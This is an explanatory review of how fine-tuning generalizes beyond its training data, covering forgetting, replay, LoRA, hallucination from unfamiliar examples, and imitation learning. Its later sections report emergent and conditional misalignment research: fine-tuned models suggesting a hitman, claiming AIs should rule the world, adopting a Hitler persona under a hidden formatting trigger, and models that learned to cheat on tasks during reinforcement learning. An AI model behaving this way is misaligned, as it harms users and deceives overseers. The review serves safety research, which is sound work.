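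They used plain stochastic gradient descent. Under Adam, a standard optimiser for language models, the effects stopped scaling linearly after about ten steps. Su and Zhang's bound allows for changes in the linear coefficients during training and still guarantees that some facts will probably survive. It held in all 112 test conditions, but it covers only facts whose margins are large compared with those changes. I would therefore use the spillover theorem to explain a mechanism, not to calculate what a long fine-tuning run will do.

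Some spillover also seems to have little to do with what the examples teach. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) describes fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on neutral datasets designed to bring out no particular character trait. The model's measured traits still shifted, by about half as much as they typically did when the training targeted some other trait.

### Feature distortion and fading robustness

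Earlier research on image classifiers offered a different explanation for failures outside the fine-tuning data. To adapt a pretrained network to new classes, developers usually attach a new output layer, or head, with random weights. They can then train only the head, which is called linear probing, or the whole network. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, found that training the whole network can raise accuracy on inputs that resemble the fine-tuning data and lower it on other inputs.

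Suppose, for example, that a model outputs v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), where b₁ and b₂ are pretrained features and v is the new head. The correct output is x₁ + x₂. The features are already ideal, with b₁ = b₂ = 1, and the head starts at v = 0. The only fine-tuning example is the input (1, 0), with a target of 1.

Linear probing raises v to 1, which makes the model correct everywhere. Full fine-tuning changes v and b₁ together, while b₂ receives no gradient because x₂ is zero. With very small steps, v² − b₁² keeps its initial value of −1, and training stops when vb₁ = 1. This gives b₁ ≈ 1.27 and v ≈ 0.79. The model is correct at (1, 0), but at (0, 1) it outputs 0.79 instead of 1, because the head v adjusted to the growth in b₁ while b₂ stayed the same.

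Training the head first avoids the problem. If full fine-tuning starts from v = 1, the error is already zero and nothing moves. Real features are imperfect, so the second stage still has something to improve, but a good head leaves less reason to change them. Kumar and colleagues compared the three methods on ten distribution shifts and report these average accuracies, in per cent:

| Method | In distribution | Out of distribution |
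|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

The gap between full fine-tuning and linear probing was widest for a model that learned from sketches and then classified photographs, clip art and paintings of the same objects. Full fine-tuning reached 55.5% accuracy and linear probing reached 79.7%. But full fine-tuning was more accurate on the two test sets that closely imitated the training data. Even when the researchers used out-of-distribution accuracy to decide when to stop training early, full fine-tuning averaged 61.3%, against 67.1% for linear probing.

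The direct evidence for distortion is weaker. On one animal dataset, full fine-tuning moved the features of in-distribution images by 0.0188 on average and those of out-of-distribution images by 0.0167. This difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but it is small.

Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, had already tracked classifiers from one training epoch to the next. Across many models, accuracy on a standard test predicts accuracy on a shifted one quite well. They therefore measured effective robustness:

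ρ(f) = acc_out(f) − β(acc_in(f))

The function β predicts a model's out-of-distribution accuracy from its in-distribution accuracy. During fine-tuning, the out-of-distribution accuracy of pretrained models rose above this prediction, but the advantage peaked and then shrank. It disappeared on ImageNetV2, a re-collected version of the ImageNet test, while some of it remained on ObjectNet. Accuracy on the out-of-distribution tests was still rising as the advantage shrank. Andreassen and colleagues tried several ways of keeping the advantage at high accuracy, and none worked.

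Neither result has become a general rule. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compares seven fine-tuning strategies across six training domains and reports the opposite ranking, with linear probing the least robust out of distribution (61%) and full fine-tuning the most (73%). The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because Kumar and colleagues expected the ranking to depend on the quality of the features and the size of the shift. Their explanation also fits generative language models less well, because these usually keep their pretrained output layer instead of training a new, randomly initialised one. Recent work on language models mostly studies how far fine-tuning moves the outputs from those of the original model, and which training data limit that change.

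### A benefit that stayed in domain

In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) found that a useful change from fine-tuning mostly did not spread to inputs outside the training data. They studied why a language model can choose different tokens for the same prompt depending on how many other prompts the hardware processes alongside it. Rounding errors differ slightly with the number of prompts, which can change the model's choice when the two leading tokens have nearly equal scores, or logits.

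They added a penalty to the usual loss:

L = L_CE + λ max(0, m − (ℓ₁ − ℓ₂))

L_CE is the cross-entropy loss, ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the two highest logits, and λ sets the penalty's weight. The penalty applies whenever the gap between ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ is smaller than m, which the researchers set to twice the 99.9th percentile of the measured rounding noise. A step is "fragile" if its gap is smaller than that percentile.

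Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty trained models on Wikipedia text with and without the penalty. On similar text, the ratio of fragile steps with the penalty to those without it was 0.87, where 1 would mean no benefit. The ratio was 0.95 on school mathematics and 0.97 on code. When they trained on mathematics instead, the number of flipped tokens on mathematics fell by 35%, but accuracy fell by 2.9 percentage points. On programming problems, the outputs diverged slightly more often than before. They could train only models of up to about half a billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently. Still, a developer who fine-tunes a model to be more reliable shouldn't assume that the reliability extends beyond the training examples.

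### Smaller and low-rank updates

The simplest way to reduce unwanted changes is to move the weights less. In the linear example, stopping halfway halves the change at (10, 0) but also halves the intended change at (1, 0). Something similar happens in language models. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found that a lower learning rate reduced forgetting in supervised fine-tuning but left the model worse at the new task, even with more passes through the data.

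Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) also restricts the update, by freezing the pretrained weights and training small added matrices, often with less than 1% as many parameters. In *SimSCOOD*, Hajipour, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested it on models that write or repair code. They removed about 3% of the fine-tuning data at a time, choosing programs with a certain length, a certain language element or similar meaning. They then tested the models on the kind of program removed.

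The table gives results for CodeT5+, a 770-million-parameter model, on writing code from descriptions. Each figure is the rate of exactly correct programs as a percentage of the rate the same method achieved with all the data. The last two columns show results after the researchers put back half of the removed examples.

| Removed programs | Full, none back | LoRA, none back | Full, half back | LoRA, half back |
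|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middling lengths | 50 | 71 | 76 | 96 |
| Shortest or longest | 5 | 26 | 77 | 102 |
| A language element | 48 | 69 | 67 | 79 |
| Similar meaning | 40 | 56 | 66 | 84 |

With all the data, full fine-tuning and LoRA were almost equally accurate (25.0% and 24.7%), so an ordinary test wouldn't have revealed LoRA's advantage. In most cases, putting back examples that made up about 1.5% of the fine-tuning set helped at least as much as LoRA. Using a larger model didn't solve the problem. Code Llama, with 13 billion parameters, kept only 24% of its accuracy on the shortest and longest programs when fine-tuned with LoRA. Hajipour and colleagues also point out that preserving what a model learned in pretraining is risky, because the model may go on producing outdated or insecure functions that the fine-tuning data left out.

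LoRA doesn't always preserve more than full fine-tuning. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 205-million-parameter model on mathematical text and found that LoRA learned less and forgot more. They measured how well the model still predicted its pretraining text, whereas SimSCOOD measures performance on parts of the new task that were missing from the fine-tuning data. A method could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

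### Mixing in old data

The loss in supervised fine-tuning on new examples alone does not penalise a model for losing its old behaviour. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves this for a model whose output distribution is a mixture, q = βp_old + (1 − β)p_new. The training loss is the divergence of q from p_new, which is zero only at β = 0, so training drives β, the weight of the old behaviour, to zero. However, this mixture does not include prompts. A real model can give new answers to new prompts and old answers to old ones, and the loss is the same whether or not it keeps the old answers.

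Replay, which mixes old data into the training, removes that indifference. Marek and colleagues add a second term to the loss:

L_total = L_new + λL_replay

The replay term penalises changes in the model's predictions on old text, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For an original model π₀ and a fine-tuned model π, this is the average over inputs x of

KL(π₀‖π) = Σ π₀(y|x) log(π₀(y|x) / π(y|x))

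where the sum runs over the possible outputs y. It is zero if the two models give every output the same probability.

Developers often lack the original pretraining data, but a language model can generate a substitute. Marek and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the marker that starts a text, and it produced medical abstracts, fairy tales and program code. They then fine-tuned it on Verilog, a language for designing hardware, with the KL penalty on such samples. This almost eliminated the drop in its scores on three tests of science and general knowledge. The choice of penalty mattered. When they instead trained the model to predict text from another model's pretraining data, it forgot more than it did with no replay.

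Replay, which mixes samples of earlier training data into fine-tuning, needs a model with spare capacity. A 6-million-parameter model pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter couldn't improve its Spanish without getting worse at English. Replay also directly constrains outputs only on text like the samples, so outputs on rare inputs may still change.

Mixing examples from later training into pretraining also helps a model retain what it learns from them through further fine-tuning, according to *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026). In a related test on a 7-billion-parameter model, further training on chemistry text least damaged predictions on examples that the base model already predicted well.

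### Reinforcement learning and KL divergence

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate answers that usually come from another source, as MetaMath did with solutions by GPT-3.5-Turbo. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Chen and colleagues compared the two methods on three tasks. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, in percentage points. "Gain" is the improvement on the task, and "loss" is the average fall in accuracy on other tasks, including safety tests.

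| Training task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss | Reinforcement: gain | Reinforcement: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

The advantage seems to come from training on the model's own current answers. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, but removing it made little difference in most of the tests. Chen and colleagues also ran supervised training on correct answers, with the model generating new ones at the start of each pass, and the model forgot little or nothing. Answers generated only once, before training, didn't protect against forgetting as well. The method requires a way to score answers and a model that sometimes gets them right.

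Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) propose in *RL's Razor* that how much a model forgets depends on the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on the new task. They trained a small network to tell odd digits from even ones, counting any even digit as a correct label for an even image, so many different output distributions were perfectly accurate. KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about classifying clothing, while measures of weight change explained only 34% to 58%. Supervised training on correct labels chosen to minimise KL divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

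Later results are more mixed. Chen and colleagues report that the relationship doesn't always hold in their experiments. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) finds a moderate positive correlation between KL divergence and forgetting on one dataset, but often a negative one on another. Each correlation was calculated from only six training runs.

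Shenfeld and colleagues agree with Awasthi and colleagues that small weight changes don't guarantee small changes in behaviour, and they observed forgetting even when the weights had moved little. The spillover theorem may also help explain why KL divergence is an imperfect predictor of forgetting. KL divergence on the new task measures how much the outputs changed on that task, which is roughly the role of ‖r₀‖ in the bound. It leaves out the overlap γ, which depends on the other inputs. In the linear example, a change of 1 at the training input comes with a change of 10 at one foreign input and none at another.

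## How do narrowly fine-tuned language models behave outside their domain?

Language models fine-tuned on narrow datasets have shown very uneven results when tested on other inputs. Some models kept almost all of a new skill in a domain they had never trained on. Others lost most of it, invented facts or recommended crimes in reply to ordinary questions. Much seems to depend on what the fine-tuning examples had in common, including features the developers hadn't considered important.

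### Skills that transfer and skills that collapse

Software agents that operate websites often have to follow rules, such as a ban on buying alcohol. In *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance*, Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model, PolicyGuard-4B, to detect violations. It receives one written rule and a list of the agent's actions, and outputs "violation" or "no violation". The data cover five domains: a forum, a map service, a code-hosting service, a shop and the shop's administration pages. In each test, the researchers trained the model on four domains and held out the fifth.

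Average accuracy was 93.3% on new examples from the training domains and 90.8% on the held-out domain. The lowest held-out accuracy was 90.2%, for maps. The same base model scored 69.0% on the full benchmark without fine-tuning, so most of the improvement carried over to the held-out domain.

The fifth domain wasn't very different from the training domains, though. Wen and colleagues had rewritten all the agents' actions in one small vocabulary of clicks, scrolls and form entries. Every input also included the relevant rule, so the model didn't need to know a new website's rules in advance. A language model supplied most of the labels, and human annotators agreed with 89.8% of a sample. A gap of 2.5 points is hard to interpret when the labels are that noisy.

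Guard models that other developers had trained to recognise harmful content did badly on the same benchmark. Three versions of Llama Guard, Meta's family of guard models, scored about 42%. Flagging every case would give the same score, because 42% of the cases are violations. A fourth version scored 57.5% by flagging almost nothing. Both the task and the text were new to these models.

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, trained models to audit the step-by-step reasoning of other models, which an attacker may have corrupted. The auditor labels each step as supported or unsupported and then gives a verdict. The researchers distinguish three kinds of attack:

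- Latent attacks use a hidden condition to switch the model to a different line of reasoning.
- Fallacy attacks insert a rule that the task doesn't allow.
- Post-hoc attacks make the model settle on a conclusion and invent reasons for it.

On the strictest measure, a 4B auditor trained only on latent attacks and clean examples scored 93.1 out of 100 on fallacy attacks and 93.9 on post-hoc attacks. An auditor trained on all three kinds of attack scored only 1.3 and 1.1 points higher. A 20B model without audit training scored 42.2 and 40.1.

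A change of subject did more damage. After training on commonsense problems alone, one model lost 48.4 points on symbolic reasoning.

A new kind of attack affected the auditors much less than a new subject did. All three attacks leave the same evidence, a step that doesn't follow from the previous ones, and Guo and colleagues find signs that the auditors learned to detect such steps. But a bad step in symbolic reasoning looks different from one in a commonsense argument, and an auditor can't learn from commonsense examples alone which features the two share. PolicyGuard-4B, by contrast, trained on four websites at once, so features peculiar to one website were a poor guide to the right label.

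If this explanation is right, a skill should survive a change that resembles the variation in its training data. The code-writing experiments fit this, since putting back half of the removed programs restored most of the lost accuracy. The explanation is still a guess, because neither study varied the number of training domains while keeping the amount of data constant. But any developer whose fine-tuning set has several parts can measure the loss directly by holding out one part at a time, as Wen and colleagues did.

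### Fabricated answers

A question can be in-distribution for the fine-tuning set and still require knowledge that the pretrained model lacks. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied this case in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They call any question that requires such knowledge unfamiliar. To estimate whether a question was unfamiliar, they gave the pretrained model a few sample questions with answers and then tested it on that question.

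Fine-tuning sets usually contain some unfamiliar questions too. On a familiar question, the model can connect the question to the answer through what it already knows. On an unfamiliar one it has no such connection, but it can still lower its loss by learning what the answers to such questions tend to be. Kang and colleagues describe the result as a blind guess:

P_unf = the single distribution P that minimises Σ ℓ(P, sᵢ)

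Here sᵢ is the target answer or reward for example i, ℓ is the loss, and the sum runs over only the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples. In supervised fine-tuning, P_unf is the mix of answers in these examples. The hypothesis is that a fine-tuned model falls back on P_unf whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

Researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on two versions of a set of multiple-choice exam questions with answers A to D. In one version, all four letters were equally common. In the other, the answers to unfamiliar questions were split evenly between B and C, while the familiar questions were unchanged. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even split among all four letters, and the second model's approached an even split between B and C.

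They then used trivia questions with written answers. A model trained on the correct answer to every question gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. For a second model, the researchers replaced the training answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know", and it increasingly gave that reply instead. A third model trained on just as many "I don't know" labels, but the labels were unrelated to how familiar the questions were. It gave that reply about equally often for familiar and unfamiliar questions.

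Reinforcement learning gave similar results. The fallback depended on the rewards, as it did with the image classifier that could abstain. A right choice earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, so a blind guess among four letters scored −1.75 on average. On unfamiliar questions, the model guessed if abstaining also lost 3 points and abstained if there was no penalty for doing so.

This resembles the drift towards a constant in image classifiers, except that P_unf depends only on the unfamiliar examples, not on all the training labels. A developer can therefore change how a model handles gaps in its knowledge by relabelling a fairly small part of the data. Training on correct answers can also teach a model to fabricate, if nothing it has already learned indicates that they are correct.

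Models that grade answers have the same weakness. Kang and colleagues trained some to predict whether an answer was true. The grader increasingly rated unfamiliar answers as true if all the unfamiliar answers in its training data were true, and as false if they were all false. These experiments used short answers and a single base model. They also don't explain MetaMath's answer about nuclear plants, because Llama 2 had apparently learned the relevant fact.

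### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on a single technical task can also change how a model treats people. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that had a security flaw but no comment or warning. In one example, the user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code also gives everyone on the computer permission to change the copy.

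As the researchers had expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code on more than 80% of new coding tasks. Its answers to questions unrelated to code surprised them. On a selected set of these questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to human interests, while the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. In examples that Betley and colleagues print from models with this kind of narrow training, one answer suggests a hitman to a user who has had enough of their husband, and another states that AIs should rule the world.

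Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after a model is fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples. The rate of this behaviour was about 50% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

The researchers also trained three kinds of model for comparison:

- Models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, so coding data alone wasn't the cause.
- Models trained to comply with harmful requests did comply, but they didn't give hostile answers to innocent questions. The insecure-code models mostly did the opposite and still refused openly harmful requests.
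- Models trained on the same insecure code, but with users who explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a class, seemed unaffected.

Betley and colleagues infer from the last comparison that the intention implied by the answers matters more than the code itself. An assistant seems malicious when it adds flaws to someone's program without telling them, but not when it supplies the flaws for a lesson.

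Other datasets have the same effect. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice on extreme sports produced misalignment rates of up to 40%. Betley and colleagues also produced the effect with number sequences. They had a model continue the sequences under an instruction to be evil, then removed the instruction and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the results, in which numbers such as 666 and 911 were common. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers most often when the test questions had the same format as the training prompts. The insecure-code models also gave misaligned answers more often when they had to answer as a Python string, and some of these models had appeared normal on the plain questions.

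Stopping training early doesn't do much to prevent misalignment, because a Qwen coding model kept improving at its task while its misalignment grew. The effect also doesn't depend on a model losing earlier safety training. A pretrained model with no such training also gave misaligned answers when the researchers placed the questions inside a web-programming task. However, it answered everything with code, so it was sometimes hard to distinguish insecure code from a hostile message.

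### Weird generalization

Fine-tuning on harmless examples can also change how a model behaves outside their domain. Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025), in *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species. The model then wrote about unrelated topics as if it were the nineteenth century, and named the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

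In another experiment, researchers trained a model on the goals of the good robot in the second Terminator film. When a prompt gave the year as 1984, when the first film is set, the model adopted the murderous goals of that film's Terminator. No training example contained those goals. The model must have connected the character and the date through what it had learned in pretraining.

A third dataset mixes 90 questions and answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a preference for Wagner, with about 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions all include the same unusual formatting instruction. After GPT-4.1 is fine-tuned on this mixture, its answers normally identify it as ChatGPT, but when the prompt includes the formatting instruction, they sometimes identify it as Hitler.

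Underspecification helps explain these results. A model that uses old names only for birds fits the bird data perfectly, and so does one that writes about every topic as a nineteenth-century writer would. Pretraining has linked old bird names to other features of old texts, which apparently makes the second model easier to reach through training.

### Conditional misalignment

Several remedies stop models from showing emergent misalignment on the usual tests. However, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that the behaviour often remains and appears when a prompt resembles the bad training examples.

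Researchers used GPT-4.1 to generate recipes. Every fish recipe contained a poisonous ingredient, and every other recipe was normal. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures with 10%, 20% or 30% fish recipes, and tested the models on eight ordinary questions and on versions of those questions that involved fish or the sea.

The ordinary questions produced no misaligned answers at any mixture. But when fine-tuned on a mixture with 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, 4.3% of the time to a question about making quick money in the maritime industry, and 1.4% of the time to one about a seafood dinner party. These are three selected questions out of eight. The model did as well as the original GPT-4o on a standard test of truthfulness, so that test did not reveal the problem.

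The researchers also mixed the insecure code with helpful, harmless chat examples. They tested the models on the same kind of general questions, with and without an instruction to fill in a template and return the answer as a Python string. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain questions, up to 90% insecure code in training | below 0.4 | below 2.1 |
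| Python format, 20% insecure code | 22.3 | 31.2 |
| Python format, 90% insecure code | 25.0 | 43.3 |

With 10% harmless chat in the training data, GPT-4o looked almost normal on plain questions, but a quarter of its answers in the Python format were misaligned. Even 5% insecure code produced some misalignment in that format. Misalignment rose on average with the share of insecure code, but on some questions it peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. Repeated training runs confirmed that this wasn't noise.

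Training on harmless data after the insecure code reduced misaligned answers much more than mixing the two did. After 10,000 harmless examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 0.41% of questions in the Python format and to almost none without it. The remaining misaligned answers came from two of the eight questions.

Dubiński and colleagues then re-examined the insecure code that users had requested for teaching, which had seemed safe in the original experiments. GPT-4.1 models trained on it answered plain questions nearly normally. But when the prompt mentioned preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of their answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o. A stated good purpose therefore reduces the harm, but training on this code is less safe than the original experiments suggested, at least for the stronger model, GPT-4.1.

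Developers use a related technique called inoculation prompting. During training, they add an instruction that makes the bad behaviour appropriate, so that the model associates the behaviour with the instruction. They leave the instruction out after training. Dubiński and colleagues tried this on the Hitler data with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without inoculation, the models claimed to be Hitler in 31% of replies to the formatted question about their name. With it, seven of ten models did so in at most 1% of replies.

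When the researchers restored the training instruction, the models claimed to be Hitler close to 100% of the time. Other instructions also brought the persona back, but the rate varied greatly between models. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never claimed to be Hitler and others did up to 90% of the time. Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, brought the persona back in many replies. A second training instruction, worded differently, was far better at suppressing the persona, and only very similar prompts brought it back.

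Two changes to the training data made inoculation more reliable. In an experiment with deliberately wrong trivia answers, GPT-4.1 was misaligned in 11.6% of cases under the training instruction after training on its own answers, and in 21.6% after training on another model's answers. For DeepSeek-V3.1, including the written reasoning behind each answer reduced the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. Removing the reasoning but keeping the tags around it produced much of the same drop, so the researchers suspect that the format helps.

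Dubiński and colleagues explain all this by distinguishing two things a model can learn from bad data. It can change its behaviour everywhere, or only in contexts with certain features, such as a code template or a mention of fish. Both changes lower the training loss. Harmless examples penalise the general change, because they include situations where the bad behaviour is wrong, but they hardly penalise the context-specific one if they contain no code or fish.

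The conditional behaviour appears only on certain prompts, but it is still broad on those prompts. The user on the fishing trip isn't asking for a recipe, and the Python format also brings out extreme political views and deception.

Narrow fine-tuning can make a model less reliable on inputs that resemble its training data, which is the opposite of what a domain check assumes. In the fish experiment, the model gave harmless answers to plain questions but some harmful answers to questions about fishing, which were closer to the recipes it was trained on. A check that scores similarity to the fine-tuning set would tend to rate the fishing questions as the better fit. Models trained only on insecure code misbehave on distant questions too, but prompts that evoke coding raise the rate of misbehaviour from 20% to 65%. A developer who knows what is wrong with the data can test for it, but someone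 who doesn't know that the fish recipes are poisonous is unlikely to ask about fishing trips.

### How broad is the effect?

Eight questions are weak evidence that an effect is broad. Language models also grade most of the answers in this research, and they may mistake a model that has simply become less capable for a misaligned one. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tried to address both problems with a benchmark called EMERGE. It has 3,202 test items on eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination, flattery and dangerous advice. For each fine-tuned model, it leaves out items from the domain of the fine-tuning data, so a model trained on insecure code isn't scored on writing malware.

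If r is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, the benchmark reports

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

This is the share of the possible increase that occurred. A rise from 60% to 80%, for example, gives 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. The researchers fine-tuned eight open-weight models on thirteen datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained on a matched control with the same prompts but good answers. The controls produced almost no shift, which is strong evidence that the bad answers caused the change.

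The table gives averages over the thirteen datasets. Capability is the change in percentage points on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions.

| Model | Average shift, all behaviours | Deception | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | +1.3 |
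| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 |

The effect is real in most of these models, but its size varies greatly and has no clear relation to the number of parameters. Part of Ministral's high score may reflect lost ability. The near-zero result for Qwen3.8-27B may not mean that the model is robust, because the researchers' LoRA fine-tuning adjusted the attention mechanism in only 16 of its 64 layers. They also trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so the differences between models are not reliable to the three decimal places reported.

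Insecure code, the dataset that started this research, scored zero on the original eight questions when averaged over these models, but it shifted discrimination by 0.18. A dataset of wrong mathematics also scored zero on those questions and shifted deception by 0.31. Scores on the eight questions track the overall size of a change fairly well, with a correlation of 0.84, but they don't reliably show which behaviours have changed. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

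Emergent misalignment varies between questions as well as between models, and a question's vulnerability depends partly on how the model represented it before fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations (the network's internal numerical values) of 32-billion-parameter Qwen models as they processed each test question before fine-tuning. A simple regression on these activations explained 20% to 50% of the variation between questions in how well aligned the answers were after fine-tuning. The method can't yet forecast misalignment before fine-tuning, because fitting the regression requires the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions.

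The researchers also measured how much each test question's activations overlapped with those of the training prompts. Where the overlap was larger, fine-tuning moved the two sets of activations in more similar directions. In a middle layer, overlap explained 84% of the variation in this similarity, against 3% for a comparison with random directions. In the last layer, it explained only 26%. This overlap is similar to the one in the spillover theorem, but the researchers measured changes in activations, not in answers. All the activation results come from LoRA fine-tuning of one family of models.

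Other fine-tuning data cause harm only in a narrow area. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, fine-tuned four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on examples that no safety filter would remove, using 1,000 at a time. In one dataset, the answers select farm animals by sex, which is normal in breeding. In another, they recommend keeping or sharing research data. The researchers then asked the models similar questions about people.

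Fine-tuning on the livestock data raised the rate of misaligned answers to questions about gender equality from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%, depending on the model. Fine-tuning on the research data raised the rate for privacy questions from at most 2.4% to 11.9–31.2%. On the eight questions from the emergent-misalignment work, the rate never exceeded 2%. The researchers use the term "context confusion" for behaviour that suits one context but carries over to another where it is harmful.

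The researchers wrote the test questions to resemble the training examples, so the rates are weak evidence of how the models behave in ordinary use. Rewording the questions lowered the rates, but not to normal levels. The researchers also found the effect in Dolly, an existing public dataset. One Dolly question asks which vehicles to avoid if you don't want a flat tyre. The matching test question asks which job applicants to avoid if you don't want an unreliable employee, and lists them by traits such as age, disability and religion. Training on 391 comparisons like the vehicle question produced more unfair answers than training on 391 random examples from Dolly.

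General safety data didn't reliably help, even with four safety examples for every original one, but fifty good examples about privacy returned the privacy results to their original level. A few good examples in the prompt also worked in most cases. As with the poisoned recipes, the problem is easy to fix once someone knows where it is.

The damage is narrow here but broad in emergent misalignment, plausibly because bad answers teach a model something about the assistant in general, whereas good answers teach a habit that spreads only to questions the model represents in a similar way. Before fine-tuning, the models here represented the questions about people in nearly the same way as the training questions, and fine-tuning moved both in similar directions. When Bakman and colleagues reduced this similarity during training, misalignment fell in most settings. The directions for livestock,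 privacy and physical safety were almost unrelated to one another. In emergent misalignment, by contrast, different bad datasets push a model in much the same internal direction, with similarities above 0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical.

A fair objection is that these tests are unrepresentative. Hardly any developer would train a product on nothing but insecure code, and such a uniform dataset does nothing to limit what the model learns. The mixture experiments partly support this objection. Adding 10% harmless chat reduced GPT-4o's misalignment on plain questions to less than 0.4%, compared with 20% in the original study. The headline rates are therefore a poor estimate of how much misalignment ordinary fine-tuning causes.

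But the same mixtures still left a quarter of answers misaligned in the Python format, and real training sets are mixtures. The effect doesn't depend on artificial data either. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on chemistry answers that people had posted on a public question site. Training on the most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, and training on the most upvoted ones caused it to a lesser extent.

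Dubiński and colleagues describe their own experiments as a toy setting and point to a more realistic case from Anthropic, in which models learned to cheat on tasks during reinforcement learning and became misaligned more generally. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on tests where the models acted as agents.

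## What happens when a model must act in situations its training never covered?

When a model acts, each action helps determine its next input. A robot that knocks over a cup has to carry on with the cup lying on its side, whereas MetaMath's wrong answer about nuclear plants had no effect on the next question it received. A small error can therefore lead a model into a state that its training examples don't include, where its next action is less likely to be right and may take it further from those examples. The same is true of software agents, whose input at each step includes their earlier commands, the results and everything they have written so far.

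Developers often train such systems by imitation. They record the states an expert encounters and the actions the expert takes, then fine-tune a model to predict the action from the state. An ordinary held-out test measures the model's error rate only in states the expert reached.

### How small errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on the damage. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let π* be the expert's policy (its rule for choosing actions), π the learner's policy, and J the expected total cost. If the learner disagrees with the expert in a share ε of the states on the expert's path, then

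J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

The bound follows in four steps:

1. Let εₜ be the chance of a disagreement at step t on the expert's path. These chances average ε, so they add up to Tε.
2. Until its first mistake, the learner is in the same states as the expert. The chance that it has made a mistake by step t is therefore at most ε₁ + … + εₜ, which is at most Tε.
3. After a mistake, the training data guarantee nothing, so assume the maximum cost of 1 at every step from then on. The expected extra cost at step t is then at most Tε.
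4. Adding this up over T steps gives T²ε.

With a 1% error rate over 100 steps, the bound is 100² × 0.01 = 100 mistakes, which means getting every step wrong. This can happen. A learner that always gets the first step wrong but would get the other 99 right on the expert's path has an average error rate of 1%. If it never returns to that path, it may get all 100 steps wrong. If the errors are spread evenly and the learner still never recovers, it makes about 37 mistakes on average. In many real tasks, it is easier to recover from a mistake.

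### Corrections in the learner's own states

The extra cost grows only linearly with T if the learner is accurate in the states it reaches itself. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, prove that

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

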